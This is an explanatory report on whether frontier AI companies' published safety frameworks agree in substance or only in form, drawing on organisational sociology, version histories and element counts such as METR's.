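# Measuring whether AI companies' safety frameworks agree in substance or only in form

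## What safety frameworks are, and when agreement between them is only formal

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its most advanced models for, and what it will do if a model turns out to have them. Companies use various names for it: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The December 2025 count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) comes to twelve published frameworks. (METR is a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

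The twelve frameworks have similar headings and share a small set of terms, such as "threshold" and "mitigation", but it is harder to tell whether they agree in substance. Two companies can both promise "robust safeguards" for a model with "critical" abilities and mean the same thing, or different things, or something that neither has worked out yet. This matters to outsiders because lawmakers in California and the EU now build on these documents, and such laws protect people only as far as the contents of the frameworks allow.

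### The if-then rule and the parts around it

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. Suppose a company worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It tests that ability, for instance by giving laboratory planning tasks to people with an undergraduate science degree, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. The company has set a threshold in advance for how much extra help is too much, and has named the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run without any filters). If the model is over the threshold and the safeguards work, the company may release it. If the safeguards don't work, the company holds the model back, and in a bad enough case stops developing it.

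The threshold in this example is close to one of Anthropic's, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the same rule in risk management terms taken from industries like aviation and nuclear power. A company picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its controls work. If the danger sign reaches its threshold, the control sign has to reach a matching one. The company justifies the match by its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. If it leaves the tolerance out, its choice of safeguards implicitly sets how much risk is acceptable, and nobody outside can check whether those safeguards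 are enough for the danger.

METR divides frameworks into nine parts. Five make up the if-then rule: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The two halting conditions are separate because a company could refuse to sell a model but keep training it. Two more parts cover testing: its timing and frequency, and full elicitation, which means trying hard enough to bring out what a model can do that a poor test result reflects a real lack of ability rather than a clumsy prompt. The last two are accountability, meaning who inside or outside the company checks that it keeps to the policy, and a procedure for updating the policy. Not every framework has all nine.

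### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Anthropic was the first major AI company to act on it, and credited ARC Evals' framework as its inspiration. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It limited the company's commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

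From the start, Anthropic wanted other companies to follow its approach. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support and called for all frontier developers to adopt similar policies. The statement highlighted Anthropic's promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. A UK government paper on safety processes for frontier AI had described much the same pattern, in which companies set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific mitigations at each, and are ready to pause if the mitigations are missing.

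The pattern became an international commitment on 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and include explicit processes to follow if it could not. "In the extreme", signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model at all.

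The text specifies which subjects a framework must cover but leaves almost everything else open. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, so two signatories can both honour the paragraph on thresholds with measures that can't be compared. Each company assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is below its threshold. Signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves none of them could comply by saying so. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided that they tell the public and give their reasons.

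Organisations that agreed in Seoul to write a document under the same headings will produce documents with the same headings. A threshold section in a 2025 framework is therefore evidence that the company did what it agreed to do, but little evidence that it reached the same view of the danger as its rivals.

The number of frameworks grew quickly. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories and four more that joined by February 2025. Compliance was uneven. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. According to the index, IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework concerns AI that runs on devices.

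### Why organisations come to look alike

Sociologists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) asked why so many organisations have the same departments, programmes and written procedures. The usual explanation was that these coordinate work efficiently, but research kept finding that daily work did not follow them. Meyer and Rowan proposed that a society comes to regard certain structures as the mark of a responsible organisation. They called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that the structures work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures avoids looking negligent and gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival.

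General rules fit particular work badly, and a company that enforced them closely would put every misfit on record. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations tend instead to let their formal structure and their work drift apart, which is called decoupling. Managers keep the formal structure, delegate the real work to professionals, and rely on everyone's good faith instead of inspecting the work. The prediction most relevant here is that organisations in one industry will resemble each other in formal structure but may differ widely in what they do. Meyer and Rowan also thought that a central part of this growing likeness was in language, as organisations learn to describe themselves in the approved vocabulary.

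In one of their examples, large firms hire economists to produce forecasts that "no one may read, understand, or believe". The forecasts still reassure investors, and after a failure managers can point to them as proof that they were prudent. An AI company could use its safety framework in the same way after an accident.

Whether it does is an open question, and Meyer and Rowan's theory is only a reason to look. They expected decoupling to be strongest where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. For example, it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated anyone than to inspect a car. Protection against a rare catastrophe must be among the hardest outputs to judge, since a year without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome under both an excellent framework and a useless one. However, Meyer and Rowan's cases were mostly schools, hospitals and public agencies, and AI companies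 face different pressures from customers, rivals and research results. They also did not think that ceremony was simply deceit. They wrote that the good faith it produces is "in no way fraudulent" and may get people to do their best.

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, named three processes that make organisations resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, above all the state. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy others. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared ideas from one employer to the next. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells their example of WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding it relied on, and the station had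 reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its small autonomous departments with a top-down organisation, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

All three pressures plausibly act on safety frameworks. Governments convened the Seoul signatories, and laws have since added legal requirements. Companies that wrote their frameworks later could copy Anthropic's policy. METR, which helped originate the idea of safety frameworks, has also written example drafts for companies, though it presents them as illustrations, not recommendations. Its role somewhat resembles that of the consultants at WNET. Any of these pressures could spread a good practice as easily as an empty phrase, so knowing why two texts are alike does not settle whether they agree in substance.

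Almost thirty years later, Powell returned to decoupling with Patricia Bromley in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012). They pointed out that most research had looked at the gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what it wrote down. They thought the gap between means and ends was more common and had larger consequences. In that case an organisation does what it wrote down but gets no closer to its goal. An AI company could run every biological test on schedule, apply every safeguard its framework lists, and still miss the danger because the tests measure the wrong thing. Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to grow more and more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their core goals. On that view, frequent new versions of a framework are poor evidence of progress by themselves.

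### Five questions for a pair of texts

The theory is easier to use as a series of questions, each harder to answer than the last. Do two frameworks cover the same topic? Do they use the same words? Does the same condition trigger the promise in each? Do they require the same action? Do the companies then behave in the same way?

Here are two invented clauses. Firm A writes:

> If our evaluations show that a model gives meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon, we will not deploy it until robust safeguards are in place. Uplift is meaningful if novices with the model complete twice as many steps of our test protocol as novices with only the internet.

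Firm B writes:

> If our evaluations show that a model gives meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon, we will apply robust safeguards as appropriate before we deploy it. We judge uplift relative to other models on the market.

Now suppose each firm tests a new model and finds that novices using it complete two and a half times as many steps as novices with only the internet. A rival already sells a product about as helpful. Firm A holds its model back for two months while it builds better filters. Firm B finds no uplift over the rival's product and releases on time.

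| Question | Where the answer is | Firms A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic? | Headings and lists of risks | Yes, biological weapons |
| Same words? | A word-by-word comparison | Mostly: the opening condition is identical, and "robust safeguards" is in both |
| Same condition? | Definitions, baselines for tests, who makes the judgement | No: one baseline is fixed and the other moves with the market |
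| Same required action? | Verbs, qualifiers and exceptions | No: one firm must wait, and the other does what it finds appropriate |
| Same conduct? | Release dates, test reports, outside reviews, incidents | No: one delays and the other releases |

Firms A and B both followed their policies, yet a reader who compared only headings and phrases would have rated their agreement very high. Shallow agreement between companies is therefore a separate finding from decoupling, which is a gap between policy and practice inside one company, and each needs its own evidence. They can also mask each other. If Firm A had released its model on time despite its clause, the two firms would have behaved alike, but only because Firm A broke its promise.

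Frameworks can differ on an earlier question and still agree on a later one. Two companies can set nearly the same condition in different words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold concerns similar people, but the two passages have few words in common, so a count of shared phrases would miss the similarity. Frameworks with a common title can also differ in topic. Cohere's framework lists malware and illegal discrimination among its harms, while most of the others concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks.

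Convergence between frameworks is substantive when they come to require similar actions under similar conditions and the companies act accordingly. It is ceremonial when only the vocabulary and structure become similar, while the requirements or the conduct stay different or undefined. Both terms describe change over time, so twelve frameworks that were alike from their first versions, because their writers worked from the same template, would show similarity but not convergence.

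The five questions do not cover whether a framework's measures achieve their purpose. Companies could agree on all five, and even act the same way, while relying on the same test that misses the danger. Measuring agreement between frameworks therefore cannot show whether they ensure safety.

### Window dressing, youth or chosen flexibility

A comparison might find that the frameworks share headings and phrases but little substance, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. There are at least three ways to interpret that result, and they call for quite different responses.

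A company may publish a safety framework for the legitimacy it brings, with no intention of doing what it requires, but a gap between framework and practice can also arise unintentionally. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded locally, without coordinating, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone planning it. The same could plausibly happen in an AI company where one team writes the framework, another trains the models and a third sets the release date.

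A more charitable explanation is that the field is young. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found most of them weak, but they allow that low scores may be natural in a field without the decades of practice that other industries have had. Companies also can't write a precise threshold for an ability that nobody yet knows how to measure.

Finally, companies may be vague on purpose and for a decent reason. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of risk assessment is still changing. A precise rule written too early could force a company to guard against the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that such discretion may be pragmatic, but object that it leaves outsiders unable to judge, before a danger arrives, whether the planned response is adequate.

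The most useful evidence for choosing between these readings is probably where in a document the vagueness sits. If the cause is scientific uncertainty, as it would be for a young field or for flexibility in good faith, vague wording should cluster around technical matters, such as how much uplift is too much, and be rare where no science is needed. A company can quickly decide who may veto a release, yet Stelling and colleagues report that it is unclear who has the final decision on steps such as pausing development. Their scores point the same way. On risk analysis, the most technical part, a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would still score only 28%, so the whole industry is weak there and the field's youth is a fair explanation. On governance, such a company would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Some companies have already written good governance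 provisions that most of the others have not copied, which youth explains much less well. These are scores for documents, though, and a company may have a risk officer whom its framework never mentions.

Changes over time also help show why a clause is vague. If the field is merely young, vague clauses should become specific roughly in the order that the relevant measurements improve. If the frameworks are window dressing, companies will probably add pages but leave the most demanding clauses as loose as before. Deliberate flexibility is harder to detect this way, because a company might keep its discretion for years and use it well. The Seoul text provides a test, since signatories agreed to explain publicly why their approach changed. A company that loosens a clause and gives a reason outsiders can check is doing what it said it would. Giving no reason is a worse sign, though it could be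 mere carelessness.

How a company acts when caution would hurt its business is also evidence. A company that keeps its wording loose in good faith should sometimes be stricter than its text requires and delay a model it could have released. If it always uses its discretion to release, the charitable readings become much less plausible. Such cases are few, and outsiders learn of them mainly from the companies, so this evidence will come slowly.

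How a company treats inspection may be just as informative. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that depend on ceremony to keep inspection to a minimum, so a company that gives outside reviewers real access to its models and records is not behaving as they predicted such organisations would. They also warned that accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies often prefer to take credentials at face value, because that is more stable and certain than checking. If a regulator has not complained about a framework, the framework may be sound, or the regulator may never have examined it.

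## Choosing which texts and versions to compare

Anyone comparing safety frameworks first has to choose which companies to include, which of their documents to read, and which date's versions to use. These choices can change the result as much as the scoring does.

### Which companies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework as they promised in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR compared the same twelve in December 2025. Six other signatories had published nothing by then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two of the twenty signatories are IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR lists separately. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments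 nor published a framework.

The twelve companies are an obvious set to compare, but not all of them train models at the frontier. A company whose models are far from any dangerous ability can promise to stop at a threshold without expecting to have to. If its clause matches Anthropic's, that is weak evidence that the leading developers agree. One possible dividing line is the training compute threshold in the new California and EU laws.

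The choice of which companies to include makes a large difference to how alike they look, even when their frameworks stay the same. Stelling and colleagues' overall scores for twelve companies run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone, the three companies in METR's first comparison, the median of the same scores is 33%. Adding Meta and xAI lowers the median to 21%, and the lowest score among these five is 16%, double the lowest among all twelve.

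Dropping the smaller companies automatically would still be a mistake. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third overall with 24%, and its governance score was second only to Anthropic's. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, a connection disclosed in the study. Stelling and colleagues included smaller developers so that their provisions could inform best practice. That is a good reason to include them when looking for the strongest clause anyone has written, but they belong in a separate group when the aim is to learn whether the leading developers are converging.

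Six of the eighteen companies have published nothing. Scoring them as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. It would also distort any measure of similarity, because blank entries agree with each other perfectly, and 15 of the 153 pairs of companies would be two blanks. Leaving the six out is better, but the findings then describe only companies that kept their promise to publish, and the industry as a whole may look worse.

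The lack of a public text also doesn't prove that a company has no framework. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU AI Office, which is not the same as publishing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, serves in Europe as a public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework. "No published framework" should therefore be a separate category.

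### Which version is current

In December 2025 METR's index gave a "last updated" date for only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The other eight companies appear to have still been on their first version. As legal deadlines approached in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company ratings by a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, but in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

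| Company | Framework | Version in METR's December 2025 comparison | Newer text by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2 (14 May 2025) | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (15 April 2025) | Rewrite announced August 2026; Frontier Governance Framework added 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | New or updated text reported July 2026 |
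| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Unnumbered | New or updated text reported July 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Unnumbered (August 2025) | New or updated text reported July 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Unnumbered | None reported |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Unnumbered | None reported |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Unnumbered | None reported |
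| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Unnumbered | None reported |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Unnumbered | None reported |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Unnumbered | None reported |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Unnumbered | None reported |

"None reported" does not establish that a framework is unchanged, because the Future of Life Institute's remark covered only the five large developers. Anyone starting a comparison should save a copy of each framework from the company's own page that day. Nine of the twelve frameworks had no version number in METR's list, so the date is the only way to tell one version of those texts from another.

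xAI's case shows what goes wrong without dates. METR (2025) compared the same twelve companies in March 2025, but used xAI's draft. That draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 removed them. An analyst who set xAI's draft beside the other companies' texts from late 2025 would credit xAI with thresholds it had already abandoned. In between, in July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the thresholds in the draft, according to Stelling and colleagues.

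Mixing dates can also create a false trend or hide a real one. If an analyst compares Anthropic's 2026 text with Amazon's from 2025 and finds a wide gap, part of it may come from a year of new laws and new models rather than from disagreement between the two companies. The analyst can avoid this by comparing the versions each company had in force on the same date. A study of convergence needs at least two such dates and the same companies at both. METR's comparisons covered three companies in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, so a simple before-and-after measure would mix changes in the texts with the effect of adding nine companies.

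### Anthropic's nine versions and its second document

Anthropic's policy is the best documented. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes back to the first version, and METR still listed version 3.4 as the newest in November 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New thresholds; general testing requirements in place of some fixed ones |
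| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; threshold for automating AI research split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More types of insider excluded from one security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automating AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Oversight trust may request outside review of risk reports |
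| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automating AI research revised again; new rules on what risk reports cover and who sees them |

Five of the nine versions date from 2026, so a citation of "Anthropic's 2026 policy" could refer to any of the five. Version numbers roughly indicate the size of a change, as 2.2 amended a footnote and 3.0 replaced the whole text. A company's own description of an update is less reliable. Anthropic wrote on its website that the changes in 3.1 did not significantly alter the substance, but its change log lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automating AI research. That threshold is among the most important in the document, so anyone coding it should read the text from before and after the change.

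Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 came out after their assessment closed, so their 34% score for Anthropic describes a policy that is no longer in force. They chose the Responsible Scaling Policy over the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, because they considered the policy more comprehensive.

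That was a reasonable choice for a study of what companies commit to, but it excluded the document more closely tied to the law. California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and Anthropic says it addresses that law's specific definitions in separate compliance frameworks. The compliance document would be the natural text for a study of what a regulator could enforce.

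We don't know how the compliance document would have scored, but the published figures limit how much the choice could have mattered. Anthropic led OpenAI by one percentage point, so a slightly lower score would have put OpenAI first. The median would hardly have changed, since it would have been about 17% even if Anthropic had scored zero. The choice could have had more effect on the peer ceiling, the score for combining the best provisions found anywhere, because only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated risk officer. If the compliance document had left that post out, the industry's best documented practice would have been weaker.

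OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation", with the newer Frontier Governance Framework applying parts of it to particular legal duties, but the newer document covers some risks that the older one omits. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's reason, that such risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and found it unconvincing. The Frontier Governance Framework includes "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and sets no levels for it. Whether an analyst records OpenAI as addressing manipulation therefore depends on which document they use. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind covered all four risk areas they looked for, and OpenAI would probably have joined it if they had been able to count the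 later document.

Even basic definitions can differ. OpenAI's legal document defines a risk as systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy has, since version 3, reserved "catastrophic" for things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Much of this difference probably comes from comparing a legal document with a voluntary one, rather than from a disagreement between the companies about how much harm matters.

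It is best to compare voluntary policies with voluntary policies and legal documents with legal documents. Merging a company's voluntary policy with its legal document would credit the company with the better clause from each, an advantage that a rival with a single document doesn't have.

### Frameworks only, or everything a company publishes

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had made public, including research papers and model cards, the documents that describe a model and its test results at release. For the later study, SaferAI read only the frameworks, for three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a model card or paper may record something a company did once. For example, Anthropic described a kind of open-ended testing in 2022, and outsiders can't tell whether that was a lasting practice or a discontinued experiment.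 Second, large companies publish far more than small ones, so a wide scope may favour them. Third, model cards vary so much in depth, even between models from one company, that they are hard to score consistently.

The narrow scope can change the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, just above Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also put Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. The broader ratings also count work such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does better. Meta's one-point lead with SaferAI is too small to mean much, but its fall to a quarter of Google DeepMind's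 score on AI Lab Watch is hard to attribute to noise.

The narrow scope leaves out what companies actually do. A company can score highly by writing well even if it does little, and one that does careful work will score badly if it writes little about it. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that companies should publicly document the practices the researchers looked for.

The drawback has probably grown since they made their choice. From version 3.0, Anthropic has moved much of the detail out of its policy and into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals that the company says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report produced every three to six months. The Roadmap can change while the policy stays the same. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), of building an internal method at least as good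 at getting round its safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty together. It met the goal on 6 October and took it off the Roadmap on 19 October, with no new version of the policy.

SaferAI's first reason also applies less to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with these reports or to report any changes, so they bind it more than an ordinary model card would. A sensible rule would be to read a companion document whenever the framework commits the company to maintaining it, and to score its contents as strongly as the company states them. For example, Anthropic's Roadmap goals would count only as goals.

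Some commitments appear only outside the frameworks. In September 2026, two months after version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework came out, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it in an essay to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) wrote that work with these evaluators had begun and that he hoped to formalise such steps over time. An analyst reading only frameworks would have missed one of the year's more notable promises. But a chief executive can drop a promise made in an essay without amending any policy, so it should carry less weight than a clause in a framework. Such promises are better kept in a separate, dated record and later compared with what the company did.

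### What a comparison should state about its texts

- The companies it covers, the rule for including them, and any that a reader might expect but won't find.
- The title, version number and effective date of every document, with a saved copy.
- The single date on which all the chosen versions were in force, or an explanation of why there isn't one.
- Any second framework from the same company, and the reason for choosing between them.
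- Whether model cards, risk reports or public statements count, and for what.
- How it treats companies with no published framework.
- Any work its authors have done for the companies they compare.

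## Recording which elements the frameworks share

After choosing the texts, an analyst can start by listing the parts a safety framework might have and counting how many documents contain each one. This method, called common-element analysis, can show whether frameworks cover the same topics, but it shows much less about whether they require the same action, and it is easy to read too much into the totals.

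The main example is METR's *Common Elements* series, with editions in August 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. METR also revised the first edition in November 2024. The updates listed on METR's website run to November 2026 and include no later edition.

The method has four steps:

1. Write a list of elements, with a short definition of each.
2. Read every framework for passages that fit a definition. A keyword search isn't enough, because companies use different names for the same thing. A capability threshold is a "Critical Capability Level" at Google DeepMind and a "High" or "Critical" level at OpenAI.
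3. Copy out each passage, with its page number.
4. Mark the element present or absent in each framework, and add up the marks.

METR, for example, defines the element "updating policies over time" as an intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so. In its framework, Microsoft promises to discuss possible improvements every six months and requires its Chief Responsible AI Officer to review any change before the company adopts it. This fits the definition, so an analyst marks the element as present in Microsoft's framework.

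Copying out the passages is tedious but worthwhile, because readers can then check each mark against the wording behind it. METR prints excerpts under each heading, company by company, and several of the marks deserve a second look.

### The December 2025 count

In December 2025, METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks and named the companies that have each one. Subtracting those companies from the twelve gives the last column of the table.

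| Element | Frameworks with it | Not found in |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Update policy | 12 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
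| Capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The marks add up to 89 out of a possible 108, or 82%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. Most of the frameworks therefore share most of the elements, though they may still differ in substance.

METR says its report is descriptive and makes no recommendations, and it stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than catastrophes, and Cohere writes mainly about risks to its business customers. Magic and xAI rely on numerical benchmarks far more than the others do. METR also warns that a gap between a framework and the law doesn't necessarily mean that a company is breaking the law, because METR may have overlooked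 a passage or the company may keep separate compliance documents. It adds that some companies may cover parts of accountability in other policies.

Overlooking a passage or a separate document can deny a company credit it deserves, but giving credit too easily is probably a more common error.

### A list drawn from three frameworks

For its first edition, METR read the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and grouped the themes they shared under eight headings. It presented these as elaborations of what companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024. By March 2025 there were twelve policies, and METR set out to check whether the nine new ones had the same components. It split the heading on halting into one for deployment and one for development, and renamed "covered threat models" as "capability thresholds". It applied the rest of the 2024 list unchanged to all twelve policies.

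A list made this way is inductive, meaning it comes from the texts themselves and not from a theory of what a good framework needs. The advantage is that no company can complain that METR judged it by another industry's standard, since every item came from what AI companies had already written.

The drawback is that the three pioneers were almost certain to score highly, and they hold all 27 marks available to them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rewritten their frameworks since 2024 and could have dropped something, but including the pioneers still raises the totals. The nine later companies hold 62 of 81 marks, or 77%. The effect is larger for the rarer elements. Seven of the twelve frameworks mention capability elicitation, but only four of the nine later ones do.

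An inductive list also has no place for anything the later companies added. Cohere notes that its customers may run their own tests before launching a product built on its models. NVIDIA sorts its models into risk categories partly by intended use and level of autonomy. The table has no row for either idea. If five of the later companies had agreed on a safeguard that the earlier ones never thought of, METR's count would not have shown it, so the method can understate agreement.

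A list of elements drawn from the earliest frameworks also cannot reveal what they all left out. Anthropic promises to bring risks down to "acceptable levels", and Google DeepMind describes when a model poses "an acceptable level of risk". METR notes in a footnote that there is no consensus on how to determine what is acceptable, but its table has no row for whether a company tries to. Stelling and colleagues did look for a stated risk tolerance, because they took their criteria from established risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* compares the frameworks with international risk management standards. It finds that they include concrete features, such as thresholds and triggers for testing, but often leave fundamental considerations implicit, which would be hard to notice from the frameworks alone.

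METR helped to originate safety frameworks, and published its own description of their basic components a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect. When METR records that a later company has all nine elements, it is therefore recording that the company followed a template METR helped to write. Like the headings agreed in Seoul, the marks show how far a template spread and are poor evidence that the companies share a view of the danger.

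An analyst can fix some of this with little work. Whenever a new framework contains an element missing from the list, the analyst can add a row for it and check the older frameworks again. Adding a few rows from an outside standard also helps, even if no company meets them.

### How the Institute and the Forum drew up their lists

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises what companies, governments and researchers thought about writing an effective framework. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper identifies emerging practices in three areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

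Because they drew on researchers and governments as well as companies, their list can include practices that experts recommend but few companies follow, which METR's method would have missed. They aimed to advise developers, so they didn't need to count how many companies follow each practice. A reader who wants that number needs a count like METR's.

On METR's evidence, a checklist of only the three areas would show 100% agreement. METR lists the risks that each of the twelve frameworks covers, and it finds deployment mitigations and accountability in all twelve, so every company would pass on all three areas. METR's nine elements give 82% for the same frameworks. Agreement tends to fall as the list gets more detailed, so a percentage means little without the list that produced it.

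Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the Institute also note, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that a framework sets policies for a whole company, and that somebody still has to show that a particular system meets them, which no list of elements can do. They propose using safety cases, each made up of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two.

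The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks has five headings: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. The Forum drew these from the Seoul commitments, its members' own frameworks and expert advice, and presented them as a "preliminary consensus among member firms". Footnotes match the components to numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text. So the companies being compared helped to write this list, partly to fit commitments they had already made.

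The Forum includes some elements that METR doesn't, such as an explanation of why a company chose its thresholds and how outsiders influenced the choice. But it has no component for full elicitation, the element METR finds least often. The only risk areas it names are weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and it notes that there isn't yet broad consensus on which others belong. A company could therefore follow the Forum's brief without testing whether its models can automate AI research.

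The largest difference concerns halting. The Forum lists a commitment to pause development *or* deployment if the remaining risks are too high, and claims that all existing frameworks had a commitment of this sort, at a time when only a handful existed. METR counts development and deployment separately. Its marks show how much depends on that one word:

| Rule for "commits to halt" | Frameworks out of 12 |
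|---|---|
| Development or deployment | 11 |
| Deployment | 9 |
| Development | 8 |
| Both | 6 |

Someone who wanted to report near-universal agreement could accurately cite the top row, and a critic could accurately cite the bottom one. Only Cohere has neither commitment in METR's count.

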